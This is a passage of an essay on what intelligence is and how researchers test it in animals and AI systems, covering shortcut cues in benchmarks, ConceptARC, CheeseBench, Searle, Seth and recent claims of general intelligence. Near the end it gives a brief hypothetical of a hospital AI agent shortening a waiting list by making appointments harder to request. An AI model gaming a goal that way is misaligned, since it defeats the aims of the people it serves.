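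Barack and Jaegle conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible in the strict sense. They argue that if someone built a machine that outperformed the smartest people at every task people now do, the context would have changed, because people would be using such machines too, and that it would be unfair to compare the machine with people stripped of their tools. But the comparison with unaided people would still be clear, and employers would make it. Barack and Jaegle's argument does rule out a system that performs well at every possible task in every possible context, but few people mean that by "artificial general intelligence".

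### Intelligence as surprise

The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam doubt that there is any one thing to measure. They think people apply the label "intelligence" to a mix of separate traits that helped their ancestors to thrive. Those ancestors benefited from noticing the traits in others. An early hominin who saw a neighbour survive a leopard by using a pointed stick, hiding or shouting to a friend in a tree could copy the solution or stay close to the neighbour.

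They argue that surprise catches people's attention, and that we call a solution intelligent when it goes beyond what we expected of whoever found it. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can plan a roundabout route to their prey and follow it even while the prey is out of sight. People find this intelligent because they expect little of spiders. Once people understand how an animal does something, the surprise wears off and they start to call it programming. The same happens with machines, a pattern known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described it as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Chess, for example, stopped being seen as a mark of intelligence after computers mastered it. One of the definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection, by Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, also refers to observers. It defines intelligence as the power to quickly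 find an adequate solution among what looks, to observers, like an immense number of possibilities.

This account convincingly explains when people use the word and why the argument about machines keeps shifting, but it explains less convincingly what the word refers to. Pfungst's experiments made Clever Hans's performances less surprising without changing the horse's ability. Desmond and Haslam themselves say that discovering the spiders' route-planning did not change what the spiders had been doing. If so, what a spider can do, and in which contexts, is a fact that researchers can discover and measure. People decide only which of these facts count as intelligence and how much weight to give each one.

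Their point about the jumble of traits is harder to answer. In people, the traits develop together, so one is a fair sign of the others. A person who speaks in complex sentences can almost certainly plan dinner. But a sea otter that uses a stone as a tool may not be able to count or recognise itself in a mirror, though people easily assume it can. McCarthy makes the same observation about computers. Children who can repeat a long string of digits tend to have many other intellectual abilities, but even a very limited computer can do this easily. He concluded that intelligence is not a single thing and that "Is this machine intelligent?" has no yes-or-no answer. A psychologist can learn a good deal about a child from a short test because psychologists already know from other children which abilities go together. Researchers have to find that out for a new kind of machine by testing its abilities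 separately.

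## What happens when AI systems are tested as animals are?

For more than a century, psychologists have tested creatures that cannot explain what they are doing, and some AI researchers now borrow their methods. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes two errors that these methods guard against: crediting a system with an ability it lacks, as von Osten did with Clever Hans, and overlooking an ability it has.

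Psychologists once underrated dogs in this way. They hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, so the psychologists concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward.

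Testers have underrated language models for a comparable reason. Models seemed bad at adding large numbers, partly because software cuts text into chunks called tokens before the model receives it. A common number such as 100 may reach the model as a single symbol instead of three digits. When researchers reduced this problem, the models' arithmetic improved greatly.

### Mitchell's six principles

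Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that AI research needs more of this kind of care. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview recorded in July, she recalls that her own department never offered her a course in experimental method. She proposes six principles for researchers who test machines:

- watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in the system;
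- doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments;
- vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up;
- try to find out how the system gets its answers;
- separate what a system can do from how well it performs on a particular test;
- study the failures, and publish negative results.

Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives an example of how following this advice can take many years. In 2007 psychologists showed babies a puppet struggling to climb a hill. A second puppet pushed it up and a third pushed it down, and the babies nearly always reached for the helper afterward. Five years later another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, the babies preferred the puppet that had pushed it down. The original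 study's first author responded with new experiments in 2015. In 2024 researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the study with many more babies and found no significant preference for the helper.

Unlike people who study babies, AI researchers can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point. But a language model, unlike a baby, has probably been trained on the literature on infant psychology. Mitchell points out that outsiders don't know what a model's training data contained, so they often can't tell whether a problem is new to it.

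### Questions about missing pictures

Test writers can give away answers without meaning to. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) checked for this in six widely used tests of visual understanding, three of them medical. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were given the questions without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had achieved with them.

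The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It outperformed all the leading models on new questions from the same collection and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had evidently learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answers, which a doctor could not use to assess a patient's lungs.

The figure of 70–80% probably understates the larger models' ability to interpret images. Many of the questions offer only a few possible answers, so guessing gets some right, and the models did better with the images than without them. The experiment is a good reason to distrust scores on these tests, but it does not show that the models cannot interpret images. The result also depended on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when they told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they asked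 as if the image were there.

This control can also show that a model needs the visual material to do well on a test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (October 2026) reports that GPT-6-astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks, but only 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures and videos. Without them, it passed four tasks on all three attempts. One question was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The model correctly answered no on the grounds that the director was too far away, although it had no picture or video showing where either of them was.

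### Changing the problem

A person who understands a puzzle can usually solve a slightly different one. Mitchell and Martha Lewis used this idea to check a 2023 report that GPT-3 could match or beat people at analogies. In a typical puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver must say how *pqrs* should change. Mitchell and Lewis gave each puzzle a new alphabet, with some letters reordered or with symbols such as % and & in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse.

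Those models are now old, but researchers have found similar weaknesses in newer ones with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles by François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used ConceptARC, a simpler set in which each puzzle concerns one basic idea, such as inside and outside. Testers usually give models the grids as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, but Beger's team also tried pictures.

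| | Correct with numbers | Correct with pictures | Correct with pictures, when the model could also write and run programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 4% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 5% | 7% |

People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. Judged only by its results when given numbers, o3 would seem slightly better than people at abstract reasoning, but it would seem very poor if judged by its results when given pictures.

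To find out which impression was more accurate, the team also asked solvers for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Working from the numbers, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour code, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples only because of the numbers that testers had arbitrarily assigned to colours. About 27% of o3's correct answers to the number version came with a rule that was wrong or not the intended one. For people the figure was about 7%, although the team could not classify roughly a fifth of their rules. With pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%, often because it had trouble judging the grid's size.

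The number version therefore overstated o3's grasp of the intended ideas, and the picture version understated it. But an unintended rule may still be reasonable. People might also use the colour codes if they had to work from numbers, but nobody has tested this.

In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues published 1,600 new puzzles of this kind in *ConceptARC at Scale*. Each puzzle has ten test grids instead of the usual few, so a rule that works by luck is more likely to fail on at least one. The researchers tested only models that anyone can download, which are not the strongest. The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

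That result is better than it sounds, because a model with an independent 63% chance on every grid would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The best model seems to have had a reliable rule for some puzzles and a faulty one for many others. Its accuracy also varied widely by concept, with 83% on puzzles about finding the centre and 33% on those about counting.

### A laboratory for simulated animals

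Animals in experiments usually have to move, which grid puzzles don't require. In 2019 researchers released Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional laboratory in which a program controls a small body. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that they built it because AI had reached superhuman levels on particular problems but could not generalise from them.

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) describe a newer version in a paper with the same title. The arena is 40 units square and the agent is one unit across. Some objects give reward, like food for an animal, and others take it away, like an electric shock. Reward also falls over time, so a slow agent scores less. Researchers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and movable boxes to reconstruct animal experiments. In a test of whether an agent keeps track of hidden objects, the agent must wait while a green sphere drops behind a wall,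 and then find it. The standard set has 900 tasks in ten levels, which range from fetching food in plain view to using tools.

The latest published results for language models in Animal-AI appear to be from October 2024. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 of the tasks, which 59 children aged six to ten had also done. The models replied to each picture they received with commands to go forward or turn. They completed some of the simplest tasks but seldom passed the harder ones. The children did better overall, and so did the best programs from a 2019 competition, which their designers had trained for the arena. Showing the models a worked example made no notable difference.

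Part of the gap came from the controls. A model that turned all the way around saw nothing until it stopped, so it could miss food to one side. Models also often aimed slightly off and went past the food. They could send at most 30 sets of commands per task and started every task afresh, whereas the children could steer continuously and learn as they went. The researchers suggested training models to steer first, so that later tests would measure their understanding of objects rather than their steering. These results are not a fair guide to the models of December 2026, which are several generations newer.

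### Rats, mice and text mazes

A more recent comparison, *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, April 2026), turned nine classic experiments on rats and mice into maps made of text characters. A model could step forward, turn left or right, or stay where it was. It was told to collect as much reward as possible, but not how to earn any. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 86.7% of trials on average, compared with about 78.9% for rodents and 38% for a program that moved at random.

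Claude solved every trial in the radial maze, where it had to remember which arms it had already visited. Rodents solve about 70%, and the best of the downloadable models solved 10%. But most of the leading models did badly in the shuttle box, where a signal warns that something unpleasant is coming and the animal has to move to the other compartment in time. They succeeded on 10–40% of trials, compared with about 70% for rats, although the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached 95%. Bugaud suggests that the leading models are too cautious early on and use up their 50 steps before they have learned enough. Giving them more steps would be a simple way to check.

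The results don't establish that Claude is cleverer than a mouse, because Bugaud estimated the rodents' scores from published experiments with different rules, in which the animals had many training sessions. Each model's score also counts only its best result from three ways of drawing each maze. In the water maze, a real mouse must find a platform it cannot see, but the map marked the platform with a symbol. A model could head straight for the odd symbol without learning anything about the place, just as a text-only model can answer questions about an X-ray it cannot see.

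### Descartes's test

René Descartes anticipated machines that excel at one task and fail at another. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and proposed two ways to tell them from real people. First, a machine might utter words, but it could never arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Second, it might do some things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, which would reveal that it was not acting from knowledge.

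Language models can now reply sensibly to almost anything, so Descartes was wrong about speech, but he was right to expect machines' abilities to be uneven. By July 2026 an AI model had solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Steven Strogatz, the mathematician who interviewed Mitchell for Quanta Magazine, said the model had combined two parts of mathematics in a way that nobody had really tried before. Yet in April of that year, most of the leading models had done worse than rats in Bugaud's shuttle box.

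Descartes inferred a lack of reason from uneven performance because he thought reason was a "universal instrument", which can help in any kind of situation. A machine's parts, he thought, need a particular arrangement for each action, and no machine could in practice have enough arrangements for everything that happens in life. In his view, if a machine failed at something, it was because nobody had built in the arrangement for it.

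This would describe Block's lookup table well, since the table needs a separate entry for every conversation, but a language model uses the same parameters for mathematics, mazes and small talk. When such a model fails in the shuttle box, the cause isn't a component that its makers left out.

A modern follower of Descartes could reply that training has supplied the arrangements instead. Mitchell, who has a related doubt, told Quanta Magazine that she doesn't know how to talk about transfer from one field to another when a model has "been trained on everything", at least in a field like mathematics. She also wondered whether success in pure mathematics would be like Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not necessarily lead to progress in other fields. But the model that solved the unit distance problem cannot have copied the solution from its training data, because nobody had found it before.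 Training must have given the model something more general than stored answers. Testing models on altered problems is a good way to find out how much more general it is, and the results so far are mixed.

A machine's failure may come from something other than a lack of reason. Descartes made this allowance for people. He noted that those born deaf and unable to speak invent signs, while magpies and parrots can pronounce words without meaning them, so either speech or reason can exist without the other. We should make the same allowance for o3 when it states the right rule but misjudges the size of the grid.

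### Uneven animals and uneven people

Descartes used the same argument against animals. Many of them are more skilful than people at some things but show no skill at many others. If their skill came from a mind, he reasoned, they would have more mind than we do and would do better at everything. He concluded that animals have no mind, and compared them to a clock, which measures time more accurately than a person can although it is made only of wheels and springs.

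This argument would also count against animals and people. Köhler's dog got stuck when the food lay just beyond the wire, but it would be strange to conclude that she had not understood her earlier detour round the fence. People's abilities are uneven too. A brilliant composer may be unable to feed himself reliably, and pigeons beat people at recognising certain rotated shapes. Crosby and Shevlin add that people's dependence on one another does not mean that modern life demands less intelligence, because specialising allowed some people to develop quantum mechanics and aeronautical engineering.

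Descartes could answer that the composer could learn to cook if he had to. A single failure would then prove nothing, but a failure that persisted after a fair chance to learn would count. This is a better test, and AI agents do poorly on it in some areas because they improve unevenly with experience. But a dog will never learn to cook either, however long it practises. The test measures the range of a creature's abilities, and a creature with a narrow range can still reason well within it.

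Human abilities are uneven too, but anyone who can prove a new theorem can also count the shapes in a picture, so an employer doesn't need to check. With a machine, success at a difficult task is a poor guide to how it will do on a simple one. Mitchell cites an old saying in AI that "easy things are hard and hard things are easy", and gives the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years, but there is now a shortage of them. Mitchell says AI can beat doctors on tests of reading scans, but the job is much more open-ended than the tests.

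### Does Morgan's Canon apply to machines?

Researchers who suspect that a machine is using a shortcut often reason much as Morgan did about dogs, looking for a lower explanation before accepting a higher one. For a language model, the lower explanation is usually that it remembered the answer or picked up on a cue, and the higher one is that it worked the answer out.

Morgan justified his rule by the order in which faculties evolved. Engineers develop new models from older ones, but they don't have to add abilities in the order animals acquired them. Psychologists would normally regard learning to avoid something unpleasant as simpler than remembering a route through a maze, yet several leading models that Bugaud tested were much better at the maze. A basic learning program in the same tests scored 100% on avoidance in the shuttle box and 0% in every maze. A researcher therefore can't assume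 that a machine with a supposedly higher ability also has the lower one, or that the lower one is the safer guess.

A model's training history may be the closest substitute for evolution. Language models first learn to predict text, and Mitchell's essay describes a study which found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was unlikely text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. She compares this to biases that people may have kept from early in their evolution. This is a reason to suspect that a model gave a common answer because the text was familiar, but not to suspect the same of a proof that nobody had written before.

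Experience also gives testers some reason for suspicion, since they have found unintended cues in so many AI tests. But experience does not always support the lower explanation. A model that can add any two ten-digit numbers is more likely to have learned a procedure than to have memorised the sums, because there are far too many sums to store. Fitzpatrick's advice to follow the evidence, without preferring either explanation in advance, therefore suits machines even better than animals.

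Researchers can also examine a machine's internal activity, as Mondorf and colleagues did while models worked on the grid puzzles. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, produced similar activity even when their rules looked very different. Puzzles that shared a broader idea, such as inside and outside, were less likely to do so. Morgan had no such evidence about the terrier and the latch. But the activity shows only what information a model has, and the model may not use all of it. To find out which information it uses, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the answer changed, much as Pfungst leaned forward on purpose to see whether Hans would start tapping.

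## Does intelligence require self-awareness?

Intelligence probably doesn't require self-awareness, if self-awareness includes conscious experience. Philosophers have given several arguments that it does. According to some, an intelligent creature must represent its own reasons or goals, while according to others, it must experience something. A system could meet one requirement without the other, so the arguments don't all support the same conclusion.

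### Acting for a reason

Romanes wrote that an animal using reason consciously knows how its means lead to its end. The philosophers Donald Davidson and John McDowell, who both wrote about how human thought differs from animal behaviour, supply the materials for an argument that supports part of this:

1. To act intelligently is to act for a reason.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must grasp why the act serves its end.
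3. To grasp this, it must be able to think about its own beliefs and ask whether they justify the act.
4. Therefore an intelligent agent must be able to think about its own thoughts.

Davidson argued in "Rational Animals" (1982) that a creature without the concept of belief has no beliefs. His example is a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. Davidson thought the man can be surprised only if he notices that his belief was false, which requires the concept of belief. Davidson also thought that only creatures with language have this concept.

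McDowell's claim is weaker. An animal that runs from a predator is responding to danger, and danger is a good reason to run. But unlike a person, it can't step back from its urge and ask whether it ought to run. McDowell requires only that people be able to reflect like this, not that they do so every time they act.

In this argument, self-awareness means representing one's own beliefs and reasons. It need not involve experience, since a system could check its beliefs against the evidence without feeling anything.

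The most questionable step is from having a reason to thinking about it. The rats that slowed down when their reward shrank evidently registered that they got less than they expected, but few people would say they have the concept of belief. When the chimpanzee Sultan put down the closed cane, he seems to have noticed a fact his plan depended on, but nothing suggests that he also had to think about his own beliefs.

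Gilbert Ryle raised a further difficulty in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). People can reflect well or badly, so if an act were intelligent only because the agent had first reflected on it intelligently, that reflection would need an earlier reflection, and so on without end. McDowell avoids this regress by requiring only the ability to reflect. But then a driver and a deer may swerve in much the same way, and only the driver's swerve will count as intelligent, because she could have reflected. McDowell thinks this ability changes the character of everything a person does, which is hard to confirm or refute by watching her swerve.

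Requiring the ability he describes for intelligence of any kind excludes too much. The ability is still valuable, because a person who can examine her reasons can drop a bad plan before trying it, and it is plausibly a condition for holding someone to account.

### Symbols and understanding

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass back answers that read like a native speaker's, without understanding the questions or the answers. A computer running the same program would do only what he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

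The Chinese room argument supports a conclusion about intelligence only if we add the premise that intelligence requires understanding. Under Bryson's definition, which has no such condition, the room would be intelligent if its answers were right and arrived in time, although a man following rules on paper would probably take years to produce each one.

Searle's argument draws on conscious understanding and has little to do with representing oneself. It persuades the reader because Searle would know from his own experience that the Chinese characters meant nothing to him. A program could store any number of facts about itself, and he would say that these were more symbols.

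Many critics answered that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He replied that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. This reply is less decisive than it sounds, because his own ignorance of Chinese would not settle whether the process he was carrying out involved any understanding. For example, if someone asked him in Chinese about his childhood, the rules might produce detailed, consistent memories that he didn't recognise as he wrote them down.

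Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Tim Crane, a philosopher at Central European University in Vienna, uses a similar distinction to criticize Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who doubts that today's AI can feel but takes the future possibility seriously. In *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, Crane (2026) objects that Birch does not adequately separate a simulation of a mind from a copy of one. He adds that Birch cannot appeal to computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for a mind, because that view is the point in dispute.

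Crane is right that the appeal assumes what it needs to prove. But the rainstorm example doesn't settle the question either, because some simulations are the real thing. A program that simulates a clerk adding up a bill also adds up the bill. An essay from the Long Now Foundation concludes that if intelligence is a matter of function, "imitation is the real thing". Solving a problem looks more like adding up a bill, since a correct solution is usable wherever it came from, though experience may be more like rain.

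*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) criticises both the view that fluent conversation proves experience and the view that next-word prediction proves a model has no access to meaning. According to the paper, current models show substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains, including multi-step reasoning, but lack the body, continuous learning and stable internal state that would support human, experiential understanding. Bryson's definition of intelligence requires functional understanding but not the experiential kind.

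### A single point of view

Crane has another argument, about what it takes to have a mind at all. Arnold (2026), in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, summarised it for him in an interview, and Crane agreed with the summary. With one step added to bring in intelligence, it runs:

1. Anything with a mind has a single point of view.
2. The model behind a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT does not have one.
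3. Therefore it does not have a mind.
4. Only something with a mind can be intelligent.
5. Therefore the model is not intelligent.

The evidence for the claim about chatbots is that hundreds of thousands of people may be using one model at the same moment, and it will be producing text that defends a view for one of them and text that attacks the same view for another. If one person produced all that text, readers would conclude that the person had had some kind of breakdown.

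A point of view could mean a single stream of experience or a single body of information from which a system acts. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot has a point of view in the second sense, because each reply draws on the text so far. Two conversations can therefore contradict each other just as two people can disagree. This fits the earlier conclusion about learning, that the individual is the model together with its conversation or notes, not the parameters alone.

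Birch would not accept the conversation as an individual either. According to Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, he argues that several language models may take part in producing the "character" a user talks to, so its apparent mind exists only in the user's imagination. This is a serious problem for the view that the character has a continuous stream of experience, but much less of a problem for the view that it is intelligent, because each model can receive the whole conversation and continue it competently.

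Split-brain patients are a reason to doubt that intelligence requires a single point of view. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain. In tests, a patient's left hand may then pick out an object even though the patient denies having seen a picture of it. Philosophers still disagree about whether these patients have one point of view or two, but people consider them intelligent without settling that question.

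In the same interview, Crane calls intelligence an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational, rather than a hidden property that a mind either has or lacks. In his view, people can think or act intelligently or unintelligently, and there is no further "deep nature" for psychologists to discover. His example is someone who is bad at mathematics but has sharp insight into other people. Because such judgements depend on context, he denies that one scale could have the philosopher David Chalmers at the top and a bacterium at the bottom. He infers that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

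That last step goes too far, because a machine that outdid people at every task would surpass them even without a common scale. But if intelligence is a judgment of how well something performs a cognitive task, a machine must perform such a task to count as intelligent, and Crane's argument about points of view would have to show that the machine does not perform one.

### Choosing ends

Someone who plans a bank robbery brilliantly shows a kind of intelligence, but one might ask why such an intelligent person wants to rob banks. The philosopher Sasha Mudd discusses this broader sense of intelligence in an essay for Aeon. Downes (2026), in *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, describes how she frames the argument as a dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume called reason the slave of the passions, meaning that it finds ways to get what people already want.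 Kant thought that reason also lets people judge which of their wants are rational, and that their freedom depends on this.

Mudd argues that anyone who equates intelligence with optimisation, the search for the best way to reach a given goal, sides with Hume. If Kant was right, an optimiser lacks an essential part of intelligence because it never evaluates whether the goal is worth pursuing. She worries that people who grow used to having machines predict and serve their wants will lose confidence in asking "what ends deserve our allegiance in the first place".

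To judge its own goals, a system has to represent them as goals that it has and could give up. This is self-awareness in the sense of self-representation. Whether the system has experiences is again a separate question, unless a creature has to feel something to care about a goal.

Hume's followers have a good answer, which is that people always seem to reject one goal for the sake of another. A student gives up medicine because she wants time for her children, and if someone keeps asking why, she will eventually reach something she simply cares about. Judging ends would then be optimisation with a wider set of wants. Downes admires Mudd's essay but disagrees with it, and complains that Mudd leaves out Hume's moral sense, which let people approve or disapprove of aims without relying on reason to do so.

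Even if Kant was right about reason, the robber remains a problem for the requirement. People who call him clever and foolish, or clever and wicked, seem to credit him with one quality while denying him another. "Wisdom" is a better word for what he lacks. Mudd's point matters most to someone deciding how much to hand over to a machine. A hospital might tell an AI agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent might do so by making appointments harder to request. A good manager would see that this defeats the purpose of the list. An agent can avoid the mistake by taking the hospital's larger aims into account, without having chosen those aims itself.

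### Turing and the sonnet

The best-known argument on the other side is Turing's. In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. He was asking for both experience and self-knowledge.

In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, Turing replied that on this view the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Rather than argue over this, people follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing then imagined an examiner asking the writer of a sonnet why it compares someone to a summer's day, and whether a spring day would do as well. He doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss a machine as a mere contrivance if it could answer such questions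 well.

Turing acknowledged that consciousness is puzzling, but he did not think "these mysteries need to be solved" before he could answer his question (quoted by Seth in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*).

Jefferson's defenders can reply that Turing changed the subject from what thinking is to how anyone can detect it. A person can insist that real thought is felt and still admit that nobody can observe the feeling. The defenders can also point out that other people have brains and histories like our own, as Romanes said of dogs, while a computer does not. And a language model may have been trained on thousands of discussions of that sonnet, so its good answers are weaker evidence of feeling than Turing's examiner would have supposed.

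All of this weakens the case that the machine feels anything, but it does not weaken Turing's main point that people recognise intelligence in one another by what they say and do. An examiner who hears a good defence of "summer's day" can tell that the writer knows something about poetry, though not whether it feels anything.

### Acting without seeing

Blindsight offers more direct evidence that skilled action can occur without awareness. Damage to the part of the brain that first receives signals from the eyes can leave someone blind in part of the visual field. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues asked a patient known as D.B. to point to lights in his blind area. He did this far better than chance, although he said he was guessing. Another patient, T.N., had lost the same part of the brain on both sides. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues reported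 that he had walked down a corridor cluttered with boxes and other objects without hitting any of them, although he was not aware of seeing them.

T.N. used sight to do the right thing at the right time, apparently without the experience of seeing. So at least some well-timed, adaptive action does not need awareness of what guides it.

T.N. was conscious, though, and knew that he was walking down a corridor, so his case cannot show what a creature with no experience at all could do. Some researchers, including the philosopher Ian Phillips, also argue that patients like D.B. have faint, degraded conscious vision that they are reluctant to call seeing.

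Blindsight is also a poor substitute for sight. Patients usually have to be prompted to guess, and a thirsty patient would not be expected to reach for a glass of water in the blind area. The patient lacks the experience of the glass, but also can't use information about the glass for reasoning and planning. As Ned Block explained in his 1995 paper on the confusions around consciousness, the missing information is enough to explain why the patient doesn't reach. The case therefore can't show whether the missing experience made any difference.

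### Doing and being

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defines intelligence as mainly about doing, such as solving a crossword or handling a tricky family situation, and consciousness as mostly about being. Wharton's *Are We Building Sentient Machines?*, an account of one of his talks, reports that he also separates consciousness from self-awareness, since a creature may feel something without having any idea of itself.

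Seth explains why people conflate intelligence and consciousness. They know that they are conscious, think of themselves as intelligent, and treat the human combination as the standard. They also tend to place humans above everything else, and to see human qualities in things that resemble people only superficially. Language seems to be what makes people suspect that a machine is conscious. Nobody Seth knows of has claimed consciousness for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, although its internal workings are rather similar to those of the language models that people do suspect of being conscious.

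This is a persuasive account of a mistake, but it doesn't prove that intelligence can exist without consciousness. Seth defines intelligence as what a system can do, so the separation follows from his definitions, and Jefferson could have defined his terms differently. Seth thinks the two are probably independent in principle, but he allows that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence in practice. Consciousness may also depend on intelligence. To feel regret rather than mere disappointment, a creature probably has to be able to compare what it did with what it could have done.

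Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google goes further than Seth on machine intelligence. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) quotes him as saying that few mainstream authors claim AI is "real" intelligence, and adding, "I do." He equates intelligence with prediction and holds that computation underlies it in all living things. If so, neither being made of silicon nor lacking a humanlike inner life disqualifies a machine from being intelligent.

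He may claim more than he needs to. Seth describes the governor of a steam engine, in which two heavy balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up, closing a valve to reduce the steam. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that anyone who describes this as calculating has misunderstood how it works. Yet the governor slows the engine at the right time. Bryson could probably still call it computation, since she counts any transformation of information, but "prediction" is a strained description of what the governor does.

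Seth and Agüera y Arcas both define intelligence by function, so neither makes experience a condition for it. Seth denies that ordinary digital computation is enough for consciousness and suspects that only living things are conscious. Someone can therefore accept that a chatbot is really intelligent and still be almost certain that it feels nothing.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

In February 2026 a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and another philosopher argued in *Nature* that machines had already reached human-level intelligence. Daily Nous quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems that are generally intelligent. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, present the claim as one about evidence. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains their three levels:

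- ordinary literacy and adequate conversation;
- expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
- revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make.

The four say that the leading models had already met the standards for conversation and expert performance. People judge one another by much the same standards, without requiring a breakthrough. The four also consider many qualities of human thought unnecessary for general intelligence.

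Similar announcements came from industry in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI, or artificial general intelligence, had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. It reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal. With software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, the score was 99.9%. A stable internal state, which critics often say language models lack, can therefore greatly improve performance, and engineers can supply at least some of it from outside the model.

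*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately describe the systems an engineer would have to model. It adds that audits of AI tests have undermined the evidence from rising scores. The audits are a real problem for test scores, as the chatbots that answered questions about missing X-rays showed. But they do not explain away the solution to Erdős's unit distance problem, which was not a test with an answer key. A machine can also match what people do without modelling how they do it, as Deep Blue did at chess.

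*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to using "human-level" as the standard of comparison. People differ enormously in education, culture and tools, so the term has no fixed meaning, and human abilities are themselves adapted to a narrow range of tasks. The objection applies equally to claims that machines have reached the human level and to claims that they have not.

Knowing how a language model was trained leaves open what it can now do. That limits another possible objection, that comparing outputs treats people and language models as black boxes even though engineers built the models and know that they learned by predicting text. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives both sides better advice, which is not to treat an odd error alone as disproof of general intelligence or an excellent score on one kind of task as proof of it.

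None of these claims requires the machine to be aware of itself. *Six misconceptions* rightly objects to inferring from a model's broad competence that it has experiences or is a human-like agent. Chen and colleagues could still be right that the model is broadly competent, even if every such inference is wrong.

### Would a stricter definition let anyone off?

Bryson's complaint that people add consciousness to the definition of intelligence to evade regulation and responsibility could refer to two tactics. A company could say that its product isn't intelligent because it isn't conscious, so rules about AI don't apply to it. Or it could say that the product is conscious and should take the blame itself.

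A court could hold a bank responsible for its loan program's mistakes whether or not intelligence requires consciousness. Suppose the program wrongly refuses loans to hundreds of people. By Bryson's definition the program is intelligent, and the bank is responsible because it chose to use the program. If intelligence requires consciousness, the program is probably an unintelligent tool, and the bank is responsible as it would be for a faulty cash machine.

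Even if the program were conscious, the blame would not obviously shift to it. Dogs are very probably conscious, but their owners still have to pay for the damage they do. To hold a dog responsible, a court would need to think the dog could understand the rule and answer for breaking it. That ability is close to what McDowell's argument requires, and it involves much more than having experiences.

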